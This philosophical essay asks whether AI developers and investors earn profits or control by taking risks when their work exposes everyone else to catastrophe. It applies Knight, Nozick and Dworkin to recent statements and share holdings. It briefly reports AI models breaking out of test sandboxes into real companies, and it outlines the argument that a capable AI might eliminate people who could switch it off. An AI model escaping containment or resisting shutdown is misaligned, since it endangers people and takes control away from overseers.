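# Imposed catastrophic risk and voluntary risk-taking by AI developers

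## Two kinds of risk in building advanced AI

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, take two kinds of risk. The first is voluntary risk-taking, in which founders, employees and investors choose to stake their own money and careers on ventures that may fail. The second is what moral philosophers call risk imposition, in which the companies' decisions expose other people to a chance of harm. Many of the people who build advanced AI think this harm could include the death of everyone alive. Some of them, and some of their investors, also believe they earned their gains by taking a risk. Whether taking a risk can earn someone a gain when the same venture endangers everyone else is a question for the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that asks when one person may expose another to a chance of harm.

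Both kinds of risk came up in public in 2026. On 11 May, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified before a jury in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion. The investments "worked out well because we took the risk," Nadella told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). GeekWire reported from the trial that he confirmed the figures under cross-examination and added that the return could just as easily have been zero. Nadella said that OpenAI had been a fledgling laboratory that nobody else was willing to fund, and that Microsoft had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams to support it. By the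 time of the trial, estimates put Microsoft's stake at $135 billion, according to eNCA's *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*.

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on the social platform X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in every area, and a self-improving one would help design its successors. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that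 private companies should not be making this decision alone. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. He told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and his worry was about what the race would do later.

Nadella was explaining a profit. People build a moral claim on such explanations when they say that investors are entitled to the gains because they took the risk. Microsoft wagered its own money and would have borne the loss. The entitlement is harder to defend in the gamble that Coxon described, where a few companies place the bet and nearly all the lives at stake belong to people outside them.

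### What insiders say about the danger

Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's, leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct, that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that his own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear prospect of finding one. He said that the risk from current models remained low and that the worry was AI helping to build ever more capable successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

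Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. In general, Marks added, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, while researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Marks also pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being told to. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports these posts alongside a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

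In November 2025, before starting a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that advanced AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. He still took the job because he thought the company probably did more good than harm. He also held that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it.

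Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported this suspicion alongside Coxon's insistence that the fears are no "marketing stunt". The posts embarrassed a company that was about to sell shares to the public, so marketing is an unlikely motive for them. Anthropic's own statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company first sells stock. There it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology and acknowledged that people inside the organisation share the concern. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so a warning there is weaker evidence of belief than it would be elsewhere. Yet Nolan, in *Anthropic's S-1 risk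 factors include human extinction* (2026), noted that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Not everyone in the industry shares this belief. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while those at Anthropic understand them well. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure for the risk a wild guess and thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Hubinger and Marks's statements about their own firm therefore do not show what every developer believes, let alone every investor.

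### Extinction and disempowerment

People who give odds of "doom" often mean different events, such as human extinction or disempowerment. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to steer their own lives and societies, whether power passes to AI systems or to the few who direct them. Disempowered people might live long and comfortable lives, so the harm differs in kind from extinction. Philosophers commonly group both outcomes under the name "existential risk". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term for outcomes that would bring human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to such outcomes.

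In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive route, catastrophe happens abruptly. The usual argument for it starts from the idea that intelligence doesn't limit which goals a system can have, so a very capable system might pursue aims its makers never wanted. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources. People could switch it off, and they use resources that it could use, so removing them would serve nearly any goal, even without malice. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills everyone because people might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material.

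On the accumulative route, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken political institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a related process, gradual disempowerment, in a line that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They trace the danger, which does not require any single system to rebel, to interactions between societal systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control."

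The difference affects who can be said to have imposed the risk. If one company's system escaped control and killed everyone, specific people would have decided to build that system. A slow loss of control has many contributors, including governments that adopt the technology and customers who come to depend on it, so each developer could argue that its own part was small.

### How likely insiders and outsiders think it is

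No method exists for measuring the probability of an unprecedented event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, and says that Yann LeCun refused to give one. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

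Surveys at least show how opinion is distributed among people with no special reason to speak up. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

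A more recent survey asked about a different outcome, the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts, together with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figure was 10%, including a 1% chance before the end of 2030. The faster scenario is closer to what the leading companies are trying to build.

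These forecasts are of mass death, which could fall far short of extinction, and they leave out disempowerment without mass death. Another question in the survey touched on disempowerment. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. A country can recover from authoritarian rule, so this forecast too covers only a related outcome.

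### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, begins the analysis of any risky decision by identifying the decision-makers, the beneficiaries and the risk-bearers, who are the people the decision exposes to harm. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) calls these roles "distinct but compatible", since one person may hold several, and then looks for ethically suspect combinations. An earlier version of the method, developed with Hélène Hermansson, includes the questions of how far the people exposed benefit from their exposure and whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly. Engineers still use it. For example, *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies it to nuclear power.

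In Nadella's story, Microsoft decided to invest, stood to gain, and stood to lose its $13 billion. When the risk is a catastrophe, the people who decide, those who stand to gain, and those who stand to lose are not all the same.

Developers still hold all three roles, in that their executives decide what to train and release, profit if it sells, and would die with everyone else in an extinction. Investors are mainly beneficiaries, though large ones also influence decisions. After OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Nadella objected to two candidates for a new board and suggested another, who later joined it. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored the advice. Someone who buys a few shares at a stock market listing gains from the venture but decides almost nothing. Employees are somewhere in between. Many hold shares, and Coxon, in asking fellow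 researchers to consider whether to "put your head down", assumes that their labour gives them some power over what happens.

Users of AI products benefit from them and bear the risk. Their payments help fund the next system, but subscribing to ChatGPT gives them no say in whether OpenAI trains it. People who do not use AI, including young children and people who have never heard of the companies, also bear the risk. They may benefit indirectly, for instance if AI speeds up medical research, but they have no say either, and unlike investors and users, they did not choose to take part.

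### Return, ownership and control

A developer who says that taking a risk earned it a reward may be referring to any of three rewards. The first is a financial return, such as Microsoft's profit on its stake. The second is ownership of the company and its models, including the rights to sell them and to keep others from using them. The third is control, meaning the power to decide how advanced AI is built, deployed and used.

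A majority shareholder usually has all three, but contracts and governments regularly separate them. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft capped what Microsoft could earn until a restructuring in 2025 lifted the cap. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the White House invoked national security powers to force Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, so for a time Anthropic owned two models whose deployment it did not control.

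The distinction matters because a reason for granting one of these rewards may not be a reason for granting another. Losing $13 billion would have hurt Microsoft, and it is at least plausible that whoever accepts the chance of such a loss deserves the profit if things go well. It is much less plausible that accepting that chance earns authority over how other people live. Control of a dangerous technology also differs from the other two rewards because whoever controls advanced AI also makes the decisions about the next system, so a claim to have earned control by taking risks includes a claim to go on imposing them. And if the few people who direct AI gain enough power, their control is itself a form of the disempowerment that others fear. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

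The question in each case is what taking a risk earns, not how much someone must pay to get AI built.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, does not believe that agents built on language models can on their own become superintelligent and create existential risk. A language model is a program that predicts text. Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out the answer. Newport traces the break-ins of summer 2026 to a narrow class of agents that had hacking tools and few safeguards and ran unsupervised for days. This explanation does not require superintelligence, but it is less reassuring if companies keep giving agents more tools and more time, as Newport accuses them of doing.

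In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport objects that representatives of an American company say they are building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction and probably cannot keep it from going off by accident, yet show no interest in stopping. He adds that AI companies could give up this class of agent with almost no loss of revenue. His charge does not depend on the danger being real. Someone who believes a gun may well be loaded, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

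The strength of an argument about imposed risk depends on whether it starts from the true risk, the developers' own estimate, or a reasonable outsider's estimate.

If the true risk is what matters, and it is zero, then the developers have imposed no risk on anyone and the objection to their reward fails. But nobody knows the true risk, and a good outcome would not be enough to determine it, because a venture with a 10% chance of killing everyone leaves everyone alive nine times out of ten.

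Developers' own estimates avoid that difficulty, and they are awkward for the developers to dispute. But an estimate can only be held against someone who believes it. Hubinger's figure can't be held against LeCun, and Nadella's testimony about the investment contains no estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A standard based on these estimates is also somewhat perverse, because it is hardest on people who are candid about the danger and excuses those who never thought about it. Part of the answer is that the fault lies in acting on the belief, so an executive who put the odds of catastrophe at 10% and stopped would have done nothing wrong. But the standard would still excuse a careless executive who went ahead without considering the danger.

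The reasonable outsider is someone who has looked at the available evidence and has nothing to gain from the answer. This standard holds careless developers to what they should have known, and protects alarmed developers from being accused of endangering people merely because they privately feared they were. The expert forecasts of 2026 are an imperfect substitute for the outsider's judgment, since some of the experts work in the field, but they can be used for a rough calculation. In a world of about eight billion people, a 2% chance that at least a tenth of them die, which is the forecast if progress is slow, means at least 16 million expected deaths. A 10% chance means at least 80 million, and Hubinger's figure, applied to extinction, gives over 800 million. Expected deaths are only one way to describe a risk, and people may object to a danger they never agreed to face, whatever the expected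 number of deaths.

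## The argument that taking a risk earns a claim

Investors who say they have a right to their profits because they took a risk rarely spell out why the risk gives them that right. The full argument has five premises, in which "developer" means founders, employees and investors.

1. The developer staked something valuable, such as money or a career.
2. The developer did so voluntarily.
3. The stake made the product possible.
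4. Whoever bears the chance of loss may keep the gain.
5. Whoever bears the loss should also decide.

The first four premises support a claim to a return, and only the fifth introduces a claim to control. Someone could accept that Microsoft should keep its profits on OpenAI and still think that a public regulator should decide when OpenAI releases its next model, just as landlords keep their rent under fire codes they did not write. Ownership includes both claims. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), described it as a combination of the right to control a thing and the right to its fruits.

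People often treat a claim to profit and a claim to control as the same thing. A commentary on OpenAI's board from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, sets out an argument against giving employees board seats. The argument is that investors choose to risk their own funds to finance the company, and this investment gives the board and executives the right to dictate its direction. But a generous profit would already answer the complaint that investors risked their money for nothing, so the right to direct the company needs a further reason.

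### Profit as what is left over

The idea that profit is a reward for risk is older than Knight. His chapter *Theories of Profit; Change and Risk in Relation to Profit* traces it through nineteenth-century French and German economists. Jean-Baptiste Say originally assigned the reward for risk to the owner of capital and, in a later edition of his treatise, to the entrepreneur who runs the business. Johann Heinrich von Thünen defined profit as whatever remains after interest, insurance and the wages of management, and thought part of it was compensation for dangers nobody would insure, such as the failure of the whole enterprise. But the economist Gross thought a premium for taking risks was impossible, since gains and losses would cancel out.

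Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer who covers thousands of houses can work out roughly how many will burn, so the danger of fire becomes an ordinary yearly cost for the owner. Nobody can work out in the same way whether a new product will sell. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases like this, and he thought true profit came only from them.

An entrepreneur deals with uncertainty by promising fixed payments to everyone else. Suppose a woman opens a restaurant with $200,000 of her savings and signs contracts for wages, rent and supplies that total $600,000 a year. If customers spend $700,000, she keeps $100,000. If they spend $520,000, she has to cover the $80,000 shortfall from her savings. Her income is R − C, where R is revenue and C is total fixed payments. Economists call her the residual claimant because she receives what is left after everyone else is paid.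 When revenue changes by a dollar, her income changes by a dollar and the cook's wage stays the same.

Cases like this make the fourth premise appealing. The cook gave up a share of the profits in good years in return for protection from losses in bad ones. If the cook later asks for part of a large profit, the owner can reply that she never asked the cook to help cover a loss.

In *The Price of Risk*, the political theorist Roni Hirsch (2017) traces the link between risk and profit from early political economy to modern finance. She argues that people repeatedly justified larger rewards for a few by pointing to the greater security of the many. In an essay for *Boston Review*, Hirsch adds that Adam Smith and Knight understood profit very differently but both defended it on this ground. Smith's employer kept paying workers while the goods were unsold, and Knight's entrepreneur took on uncertainty,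 which made economic life more predictable for everyone else.

On this account, the person who takes a risk earns the profit by relieving other people of risk. The restaurant owner does this for her cook, and an AI company does it for its salaried staff and lenders, because investors absorb the losses if the product fails. But if Hubinger and Marks are right about what the company is building, it also creates a danger that people outside it would not otherwise have faced. Under the traditional defence of profit, creating that danger earns the company nothing and arguably weakens its claim.

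### From bearing the loss to making the decisions

Knight is also the best source for the fifth premise. He wrote that bearing uncertainty and exercising responsible control are "inseparable". Someone has to promise to pay workers and lenders before anyone knows whether the product will sell, and only a person with property to lose can make that promise believable. Knight therefore thought that control naturally falls to the owners whose resources back everyone else's income.

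Knight argued that responsibility for decisions and responsibility for losses stay together even when a salaried chief executive decides and the shareholders bear the losses. A foreman answers for the workers he picks, a superintendent answers for the foreman, and so on up to the owners, who chose the person at the top. The crucial decision in a large organisation is whom to put in charge of decisions, and those who make it also bear the losses if they choose badly. Nadella's objections to candidates for OpenAI's board in 2023 fit this pattern. Microsoft had billions of dollars in the company and no seat on its board, and Knight observed that investors in such a position insist on a share of control.

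Scholars of corporate law make a related argument for giving shareholders the votes. The restaurant owner has to decide whether to open on Mondays. The cook earns the same weekly wage either way, and the bank needs only to have its loan repaid. Only the owner keeps any extra profit from Mondays and bears any loss, so she has the best reason to decide well. If people who did not bear the loss made the decision, they might take chances at her expense, which economists call moral hazard. *Ownership and control rights in democratic firms*, by the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy, examines how moral hazard arises when workers control a firm that other people own.

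Both arguments are about how to get good decisions out of a business, and neither shows that bearing a loss gives anyone a moral right to decide. Knight himself called private property a social institution that society may change or abolish at will, and thought it would last only while property owners served the public better than some alternative would. He suspected that the alternative would often be worse, because officials who manage other people's resources tend to "play safe", and a political takeover of business could bring progress to a halt. This is a serious reason to leave restaurants and most technology companies to their owners, but a weaker reason to do the same with a technology that its own makers fear could kill everyone, because the public would want some caution there.

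The argument for shareholders' votes also depends on who the residual claimants are. *Corporate law and Residual Claimants* argues that employees, creditors, suppliers, customers and the government as tax collector also tend to gain substantially when a company does well and suffer when it does badly, so the standard explanation of why only common shareholders vote does not fit the facts.

Workers are the hardest case for the fifth premise, as Knight acknowledged. A property owner in a failed venture loses wealth, while a worker in a dangerous one may lose health, limbs or life, "which mean vastly more". Workers also lose the value of skills they learned for one firm. Yet they get no control over the business for taking these risks and, Knight added, nothing like fair compensation in higher wages. The only explanation he could see was psychological, that people who own property are less willing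 to trust it to someone else without a guarantee than people who own only themselves are to trust their own bodies. That may explain how owners came to have control, but it doesn't justify it. A defender of the fifth premise has to extend control to workers who risk their lives or explain why only a loss of property counts. Hirsch takes the first option. She argues that if the real risks of a firm fall on its workers, its managers and the communities that house it, they should not need to become owners to have a voice. One could make the same argument for everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

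Knight's link between risk and control also depends on consent. He explained why the two were inseparable with the example of a person who agrees to accept pay that depends on a venture's success. By agreeing, that person judges the venture and exercises some power over it, since a refusal would have held it back. People outside the contracts, such as those in a distant country who might die because of an AI system, have made no such judgement and bear the uncertainty without any control.

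There is also some reason to doubt that people who volunteer for control judge danger well. Knight thought that most people are irrationally confident in their own luck, especially when betting on their own abilities, and that business attracts the most confident people. Competition then pushes them to outbid each other, as in an auction, where things often sell for more than anyone thinks they are worth, and once committed they hold on to the end. Knight was explaining why entrepreneurs pay too much for labour and materials. The same traits in someone deciding how much danger to accept for other people would be a reason for outside checks, although he did not draw that conclusion.

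### Fair holdings and chosen gambles

A moral defence of keeping the gain needs a theory of how people come to own things. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, contains the one that suits developers best, the entitlement theory. Under this theory, people are entitled to a holding if they justly acquired something unowned, or if they received it through a just transfer, such as a sale or gift, from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers putting right past theft and fraud. Nozick compared just transfers to valid steps in logic, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions. If people start from just holdings and take only just steps, the holdings they end up with are just too.

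He pointed out that the comparison fails because entitlement depends on what people actually did. A conclusion that follows from true premises is true whether or not anyone deduces it, but thieves are not entitled to their loot merely because their victims could have given it to them. By the same reasoning, a developer who has endangered strangers gains little by pointing out that they might have agreed to the risk.

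Nozick includes both gambling winnings and returns on investment in his examples of how people come by their holdings. He held that whoever makes something is entitled to it if they bought or contracted for all the other owned resources that went into it. He denied that society faces an open question about how to share out each new product, because things "come into the world already attached to people" with claims to them.

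Under this theory, developers don't have to defend the size of their gains. Nozick did not require holdings to follow any pattern, such as effort or usefulness, and he said explicitly that people need not deserve everything they receive. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth about ten times what the company had invested by early 2023. On Nozick's view, nobody has to show that Microsoft was ten times as brave or as useful as an investor who broke even. But each step by which the gains were made must be just, including in how a company treats people who are not its trading partners. Force and fraud are never legitimate ways to change who holds what, whatever a buyer and seller have agreed.

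The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin came to a similar view of gambles, although Nozick opposed redistribution and Dworkin thought that justice required people to begin with equal shares of resources. In a 1981 essay on equality of resources, he divided luck into two kinds. Option luck is how deliberate gambles turn out, when someone gains or loses by accepting a risk that they should have anticipated and could have declined. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. Buying a share that then rises in price is good option luck, and being hit by a falling meteorite is bad brute luck.

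Dworkin thought that differences in option luck could be fair, provided everyone had the same opportunity to gamble on the same terms. He reasoned that the losers had chosen a life that included the chance of losing, and that people who play safe cannot demand a part of the winners' gains. Insurance connects option luck with brute luck. If two people run an equal risk of an accident and both could buy insurance, but only one does, the difference in how they end up is partly a matter of choice.

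If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft's loss would have been bad option luck, and no one would have had a reason to compensate it. Its profit is good option luck, but few people had the same opportunity to invest in OpenAI, so Dworkin's defence of the profit is more qualified than Nozick's. If an AI system killed someone who had no part in the venture, the death would be bad brute luck for that person. Neither philosopher's account of gambling shows how one person's good option luck could make another person's bad brute luck fair.

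### Same risk, different results

All of this assumes that markets connect gains with risks, which the American writer Matt Bruenig denies in *Capitalism does not reward risk*. He was answering the economics blogger Noah Smith, who had suggested that capitalism should reward either hard work or risk-taking, which would justify income from capital as well as wages. Bruenig imagines that he and Smith make equally risky investments. Smith's pays a large return and Bruenig's loses everything. If capitalism rewarded risk-taking, they should have received the same amount. Bruenig concludes that neither deserves more than the other, just as a lottery winner is no more deserving than a loser.

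A defender could reply that Bruenig and Smith did receive the same thing, an equal chance of a large return. Philosophers call this judging an arrangement ex ante, by people's chances before the outcome is known, rather than ex post, by what happened to them. The reply saves the claim that markets can pay for risk on average, provided that risky investments do pay more on average. Knight thought entrepreneurs as a class probably made a loss, though he admitted that the statistics were inconclusive. He also called it inaccurate to describe profit as the reward of risk-taking. When someone decides to invest, only the prospect of profit can move them. Shareholders in large American companies have since done much better on average than Knight's view would lead one to expect. But markets pay a higher average return to attract money, and that doesn't answer Bruenig's question about desert.

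Other examples support Bruenig's argument. Someone who climbs a rock face without a rope takes a greater risk than almost any investor, but no one owes the climber payment for reaching the top. A gambler who bets her house on one spin of the roulette wheel and loses takes the same risk as one who wins, but the casino owes her nothing. If willingness to face loss created a claim by itself, the climber and the losing gambler would both have one.

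Karl Marx also attacked the idea in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858. He thought profit came from surplus value, the value that workers add beyond what their wages cover. In his view, a capitalist runs the risk that goods will not sell, but this risk does not create the surplus. He wrote in a footnote that part of the gain merely "appears to the capitalist" as compensation for the risk. Few economists now accept his theory of value, but one can reject it and still hold that worrying about an investment does not produce anything. A defender of the idea can answer that production takes time, and that somebody has to give up resources before there is anything to sell.

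Marx mocked economists for consoling workers who had no claim to share in the gains by telling them that at least their income was fixed, while the capitalist's was not. He compared the workers to Sancho Panza, whom Don Quixote comforts with the thought that although he takes all the beatings, he is not required to be brave. Marx also asked how wages could be called fixed if they rose and fell with demand, and if a crisis or a new machine could end them altogether. His joke applies to the restaurant owner's reply to her cook only if the cook's protection is an illusion. It would apply more strongly to an AI developer that claimed a reward for courage while the harm fell on people it had never employed.

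The best reply to Bruenig is to concede that courage itself earns no reward. When two friends bet on a coin toss, the winner keeps the money because each of them owned the money they put in and both accepted the same terms. Their equal risks lead to different results because that is the purpose of a bet. The climber earns nothing from others because no one agreed to pay for the climb. Nozick's theory also bases claims on ownership and agreement, so "we took the risk" becomes short for an agreement in which Microsoft put up its money and OpenAI promised a share of the proceeds.

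Bruenig complains that defenders of capitalism shift between frameworks in this way, relying on desert until it fails and then on voluntary agreement. He thinks agreement fails too, because property law is itself a restraint that people never agreed to. If that were right, no one could fairly keep the winnings of any bet, including the one between the friends, and few people would accept that. Still, his complaint shows that once a developer relies on agreement, the size of the risk and the courage it took no longer matter. The strength of the argument then depends on the developer's title to the stake and the consent of the people affected.

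### What makes a gamble fair

The reply narrows the fourth premise to the principle that people may keep the results of a gamble when the stake was their own, they put it up freely, everyone who could lose agreed to the terms, and the gain came from what they staked. A simple case supports each condition.

A gambler's claim to the winnings depends on their claim to the stake. Someone who wins at cards with stolen money has a weak claim to the winnings, even if the game was honest. This matters because, as Knight observed, what people own results mostly from what they started with, then from their earlier contracts and use of their property, and finally from luck.

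The need for free choice comes from Dworkin's distinction between the results of chosen gambles and brute luck. If a gangster forces a man to bet his savings and he loses, the loss is bad brute luck, and he can demand the money back. The usual reason for letting a winner keep the prize is that she accepted the possible loss in advance. That reason doesn't apply if someone forced her to play or would have covered her loss.

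Most people forget the condition that everyone who could lose must agree, because in ordinary bets only the players can lose. Suppose two neighbours play cards, and the loser must burn down the house of a third neighbour, who knows nothing about it. Both players follow the rules they agreed on, but those rules cannot make it acceptable to risk the third neighbour's house, and the winner could hardly defend the prize by saying the game was fair. Contracts in general have this gap. Knight remarked that in the real world no contract represents everyone whose interests it affects, and he listed this alongside predation as a departure from voluntary dealing that has to be taken into account.

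Finally, the gain has to come from the thing staked, on the terms that applied to it. This condition separates a right to returns from a right to control. A gambler who bets $100 on a horse may collect the winnings but does not acquire the racecourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* discusses the philosopher Christopher McMahon's example of lending a car to friends. The owner can ask for it back, but owning the car does not give them full authority over everything the friends do. McMahon argued that managers have power over employees because public law gives it to them, and the encyclopedia adds that shareholders do not own a modern corporation as a family owns its shop. If investing in a business does not by itself give someone authority over the people who work there, it is even harder to see how it could give them authority over people who don't.

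### The restaurant and the AI company

The restaurant owner meets these conditions well enough. She risked her own savings, and if she borrowed more, the bank knew the terms. Nobody made her leave her old job. If the restaurant fails, the others who lose are mainly her lender, suppliers and staff, who all signed contracts. A cook who was worried about the business could have asked for higher pay or worked elsewhere. A rival café may lose customers to her, but it had no right to them. Her profits come from selling meals, and she claims control only over her own menu and kitchen.

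Even so, the agreement is incomplete, because her ovens could start a fire that spreads to the flat upstairs, and the tenants there never agreed to that risk. People tolerate this because the danger is small and familiar, building inspectors limit it, and the tenants' own stoves endanger her too. If a fire did damage the flat, most people would say that she owed the tenants for repairs but could keep the profits of earlier years. So someone who puts others at risk without their agreement can sometimes keep her claim to a return, but owe them compensation for any damage. Developers can make the same argument about the dangers of AI only if someone would be able to pay the compensation and the people owed it would still be alive.

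An AI company's claim to own its stake is mostly sound. Microsoft invested its own money, and engineers who gave up other jobs staked their own careers. The company's right to the rest of what went into the product is more doubtful. Under Nozick's rule, makers own a product only if they bought or contracted for every other owned resource in it. AI companies trained their models on text and images by millions of people, most of whom had no contract with them. Authors and companies have fought in court over whether published writing counts as an owned resource when a machine learns from it. A payment could probably settle that dispute without ending the developer's claim.

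Nobody forced the founders and investors to take part either, but some of them weaken their own case by saying that competition leaves them no choice. A company cannot easily claim credit for choosing a risk and also excuse itself by saying it had to take it. Developers who say that a rival would have built the same thing anyway also weaken the third premise, that their stake made the product possible, because by their own account it made only their version possible.

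The source of a gain matters mainly when the gain is control. Income from subscriptions and licences is a return on the money and work that went into a model. Investors did not contribute the power to decide how a technology changes everyone else's work, politics or safety, and the customers who paid for access did not have that power to sell.

Most of the money that AI companies now earn from ordinary uses is no more troubling, as far as agreement goes, than the restaurant's earnings. The problem arises when a company uses that money to build systems that it believes might escape control. Investors, employees and customers have accepted some terms, but they could not do so on behalf of a child in another country who would die in the catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger fear. Even if the company paid every author whose work it used and left every decision about deployment to its customers,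 that child would still not have agreed to the risk.

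## What developers stake and what everyone else stakes

Investors in an AI company stake money, and its founders and staff stake time, reputation and shares they have not yet earned. People outside the company could lose their lives or their say over the future, but these are stakes only in a loose sense because they never chose to risk them.

### What investors can lose

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI in a January 2023 memo to the board. If the investment would pay either $92 billion in total or nothing, it would break even on average with a 13/92, or about 14%, chance of success. Microsoft could therefore have accepted about an 86% chance of losing its whole investment without expecting a loss on average.

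Microsoft risked more than cash. According to GeekWire, Nadella called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and came to depend on another company for much of its core technology. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake worth $135 billion. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept 26%, and employees, former employees and outside investors owned the other 47%, American Bazaar reported.

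Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two largest outside holdings, taken from the final prospectus. The table compares them with those of the founders and staff, all valued at $83 a share.

| Holder | What they put in | Holding at the listing | Votes |
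|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6%, worth $161 billion | None |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | None |
| Seven co-founders | Work since 2021 | About $20 billion each | 50.1%, through one special share |
| About 5,300 employees | Work, and pay they might have earned elsewhere | Options and shares worth nearly $250 billion | A special class of share that votes on limited matters |

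These are gains on paper, and the share price fell from about $97 to $85 on the second day of trading. But unlike ordinary shareholders, Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion on Google's computing services by 2033 and at least $110 billion on Amazon's by 2036, whether or not it uses them. As long as Anthropic stays solvent, both companies will earn money from these contracts even if their Anthropic shares do badly.

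Anthropic had also used up little of its investors' money by the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Shareholders could still lose their money, because he put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers are paid before shareholders when a company fails.

### Limited liability

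Under limited liability, the usual rule for companies, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose the restaurant owner from the earlier example had set up a company and put her $200,000 into it. If a fire in her kitchen does $1 million of damage to the building, the company pays what it has, she loses her $200,000, and the neighbours or their insurers bear the rest.

The same rule covers someone who bought one Anthropic share for $83, a price that valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. If the company became liable for $2 trillion of damage, its shares would be worthless, and shareholders would lose no more if the damage came to $20 trillion. Executives and engineers can be personally liable for their own wrongdoing, but an investor who only holds shares usually is not.

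A good defence of this rule is that, without it, few people would buy shares in a company they did not run, and large projects would struggle to raise money. Lenders and suppliers know about the limit and can ask for security or a higher price. The defence is weaker for people who have no dealings with the company, because they had no chance to bargain over the losses that shareholders will not cover. Liability law and insurance can push some of the cost back onto the company, though Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported.

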